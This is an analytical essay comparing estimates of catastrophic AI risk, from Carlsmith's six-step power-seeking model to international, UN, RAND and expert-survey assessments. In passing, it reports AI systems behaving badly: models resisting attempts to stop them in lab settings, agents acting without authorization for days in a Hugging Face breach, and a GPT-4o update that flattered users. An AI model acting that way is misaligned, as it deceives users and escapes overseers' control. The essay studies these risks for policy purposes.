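Jackson and colleagues object that most thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently. A company may promise to act if its model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, but two careful evaluators could disagree about whether it does. SB 53, a California law, is more precise about harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators still have to work out how a test score relates to harm on that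 scale.

Capability thresholds also don't catch dangers that don't depend on a new skill. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would have stayed within any limit on hacking or weapons knowledge. Pricing software learned to keep prices high using only a table of 3,375 numbers.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the best-known attempt to calculate the chance that AI systems escape human control. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

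| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable systems that plan strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
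| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the two steps he put at 40 percent, which are among the most disputed. Raising both to 80 percent and leaving the other steps unchanged gives 21 percent, while lowering both to 10 percent gives 0.3 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, about what doubling just one of the two would give.

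One objection to multiplying steps in this way is that the result depends partly on how many steps the author divides the scenario into. A person who gives each of six steps a 50 percent chance gets a total of 1.6 percent. If the same person splits each step in two and gives each half a 50 percent chance, the total for the same scenario falls to 0.02 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and thinks people are too reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent.

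People also forget how strongly the steps depend on one another. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, two later steps each have a 70 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. The average for each step is 40 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 16 percent. But the true chance of both is 25 percent, because if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each probability is supposed to be conditional on the earlier steps, but it is difficult to estimate a probability while imagining that four uncertain things have already happened.

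More elaborate models have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that could be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, and their builders rarely justify doing so.

A single chain also covers only one route. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which no system has to seek power. If four independent routes each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be almost 19 percent. A sceptic, on the other hand, can fairly object that the percentages have no track record, and that the precision of 5.1 percent makes one careful person's opinion look like a measurement.

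The chain is still worth keeping despite these problems, because it helps people locate their disagreements. Two people whose estimates are 0.3 and 21 percent can find out within minutes that they differ about whether safe systems are harder to build, and then argue about that. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that risk models in general are worth building even before anyone fills in the numbers.

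### Two international assessments

Official bodies have mostly avoided stating the risk as a single percentage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed published research with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. Defenders of all three views took part, so cautious wording was almost inevitable. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. The writers included Sayash Kapoor, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's co-author Raymond Douglas, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell.

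Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This would require abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can rent computers has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot.

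They concluded in February 2026 that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. They found that agents still failed at long tasks, and that models had persisted despite attempts to stop them only in certain laboratory settings. They did not estimate a probability, because experts disagree widely and the evidence does not show how today's behaviour would carry over to more capable systems. They also wrote that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will appear when they train a new model.

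The breach of Hugging Face five months later made part of this look dated. Many of the agents worked for days on a shared project, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. But people shut them out, so the breach was not a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' strict definition.

The other assessment is the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, reviewed existing evidence. They describe the result as a broad consensus, which no member has to endorse on every point. The panel adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that the gap between abilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also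 finds that methods for assessing agents' emergent behaviour are underdeveloped.

In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face breach and compared it with wider research. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. These are nearly the same three conditions as in the February assessment. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

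A danger that experts can't estimate isn't necessarily small, though some people may conclude that it is. If nobody knows whether a bridge can carry a lorry, it makes sense to inspect the bridge before the lorry crosses.

### Extinction and irreversible harm

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organization, started from human extinction and worked backward to how AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not describe a case in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. Killing everyone would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Among other things, an AI system would need to aim at extinction and keep operating without people to maintain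 it.

This makes extinction as an accidental side effect look unlikely. It is much less reassuring about other unintended effects, because AI could change how people vote, hire or prescribe medicine without meeting any of those conditions.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047. The report draws on experiments, simulations and the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. It concludes that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes "potentially irreversible harms". It notes that experts disagree on the probability of such harms and does not give its own estimate.

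To anticipate unforeseen harms, Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to treat models, simulations and comparable historical cases as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. Lawmakers should also consider early design choices, which can set a technology's course for decades. Because even perfect safety rules would not prevent every harm, the researchers also want a system for reporting problems after release. They did not examine AI's effects on jobs, so their work does not address a large part of the argument about gradual disempowerment.

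### What 272 experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds, covering 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and civilization-scale damage to something like democracy.

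The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if organizations and governments carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. They gave 16.6 percent to competition between developers or states, which could lead them to release unsafe systems. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent. These included inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power, which would be collective effects more than the result of a single AI system disobeying instructions.

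These numbers are alarming, but they call for caution. A catastrophe could be purely financial, and a single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had only one kind in mind. They describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real events. The range for the top figure, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

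The 24 risks also overlap. If 18 of them each had a 10 percent chance, the other six each had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89 percent. If one underlying disaster accounted for all of them, that chance could be as low as 21.5 percent. Readers can't tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth.

The top two entries, dangerous capabilities and competition, are both sources of risk in Jackson and colleagues' terms. Each can lead to many outcomes, and the experts may have had different ones in mind when they gave their ratings.

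### Developers grade themselves

AI companies also publish their own assessments. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". A developer is well placed to judge this risk because it knows the training history and can test versions of a model that outsiders never see, but it also has an obvious interest in finding the risk low.

The UN panel found in July that developers set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that developers and governments bear the most responsibility for AI risks, while users and the general public are the most exposed. This means developers often decide how much risk is acceptable when other people would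 bear the harm.

Self-assessment has some value, since OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra at considerable cost. But a rating for one model is a poor guide to the total risk from all models. If companies released 20 models in a year and each had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a serious incident, each might deserve a "low" rating, but the chance of at least one incident would be almost 10 percent.

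### The conclusions side by side

| Who | Method | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six probabilities multiplied together | About 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, later raised to over 10% | One person's judgment, very sensitive to two steps |
| Bengio and colleagues | Review of research with international experts | Early signs of relevant abilities, not enough for loss of control | Likelihood uncertain, experts divided |
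| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Review of evidence in July, study of one incident in September | Safeguards are falling behind, and stopping one incident does not guarantee future control | Broad agreement on the gap, no prediction of severe loss of control |
| RAND | Three extinction scenarios worked backward | Extinction would be very hard to cause | Cannot be ruled out |
| Saeri and colleagues | Three rounds of anonymous estimates | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 risks within five years | Expert belief, not measured frequency |
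| Bommasani and colleagues | Research, history and simulations | Some harms could be severe and irreversible | No probability given |
| Anthropic | Its own assessment of its own model | Low misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5 | Developer rates itself |

None of the outside analyses dismisses severe harm or shows that it is the likely result. Comparing their percentages doesn't show which is more pessimistic, because they cover different events over different periods. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5 percent is for a financial disaster by 2030, whereas Carlsmith's 5 percent is for nearly everyone permanently losing power by 2070, so the two estimates are compatible.

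The analyses conflict most clearly over what counts as losing control. The UN panel requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, whereas Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that people stop only by luck, after days of unauthorized activity, could meet only the first definition. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether loss of control has already begun comes from this difference.

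The agreement between the official bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their conclusions aren't independent. They drew on the same research and some of the same people. Bengio led one assessment, co-chairs the UN panel and reviewed a draft of the California report, and Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer worked on both the California report and the international one.

### What testing one model leaves out

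Most of the evidence behind these analyses comes from tests of individual models. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that such tests miss harms that arise when parts of a larger system interact. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies all this as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the system files a formal report about a passing remark, even though each part did roughly what its makers built it to do.

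An auditor who tested only the language model would find that it responded sensibly to the information it received. Each company involved sees its own part and usually little of the rest. Testing every combination of parts is also nearly impossible. A product with five parts, each available in four versions, has 1,024 combinations, and an agent that chooses its own tools can create new combinations as it works.

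Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace effects through the whole chain as well as test models. Their example is invented, so it shows how such harm could arise but not how often it does. Their approach also covers only one product. It would not reveal that two petrol stations' pricing programs had learned to avoid a price war, because each program belongs to a separate system that may be working correctly.

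A related problem is that the formal methods have trouble with feedback loops in slow social effects. A Bayesian network, one of the main tools that Jackson and colleagues discuss, is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. In its standard form, the arrows can't form a loop. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument involves many loops. For example, companies use profits from AI to lobby for weaker rules, and the weaker rules bring more profits. Analysts can extend the method to handle loops, but they then need many more numbers that nobody has measured.

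Bengio and colleagues distinguish "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine control, from the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and they discuss the passive kind partly in a separate chapter on human autonomy. There they cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI within three months of getting AI support, so there is some evidence of the loss of skill that could make AI hard to switch off. But they call the idea that many such losses could add up to a wider breakdown "highly speculative", and note that nobody yet has a method for detecting it.

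Analysts therefore know least about the collective effects that would be hardest to trace to a culprit. They could start to study these effects by testing populations of agents, as economists have done with pricing software, and by using agents from different makers with different instructions and information. The UN panel already lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents as risks to study. A company that certifies its own model has little reason to pay for such a test, since the result would depend as much on its competitors' models as on its own.
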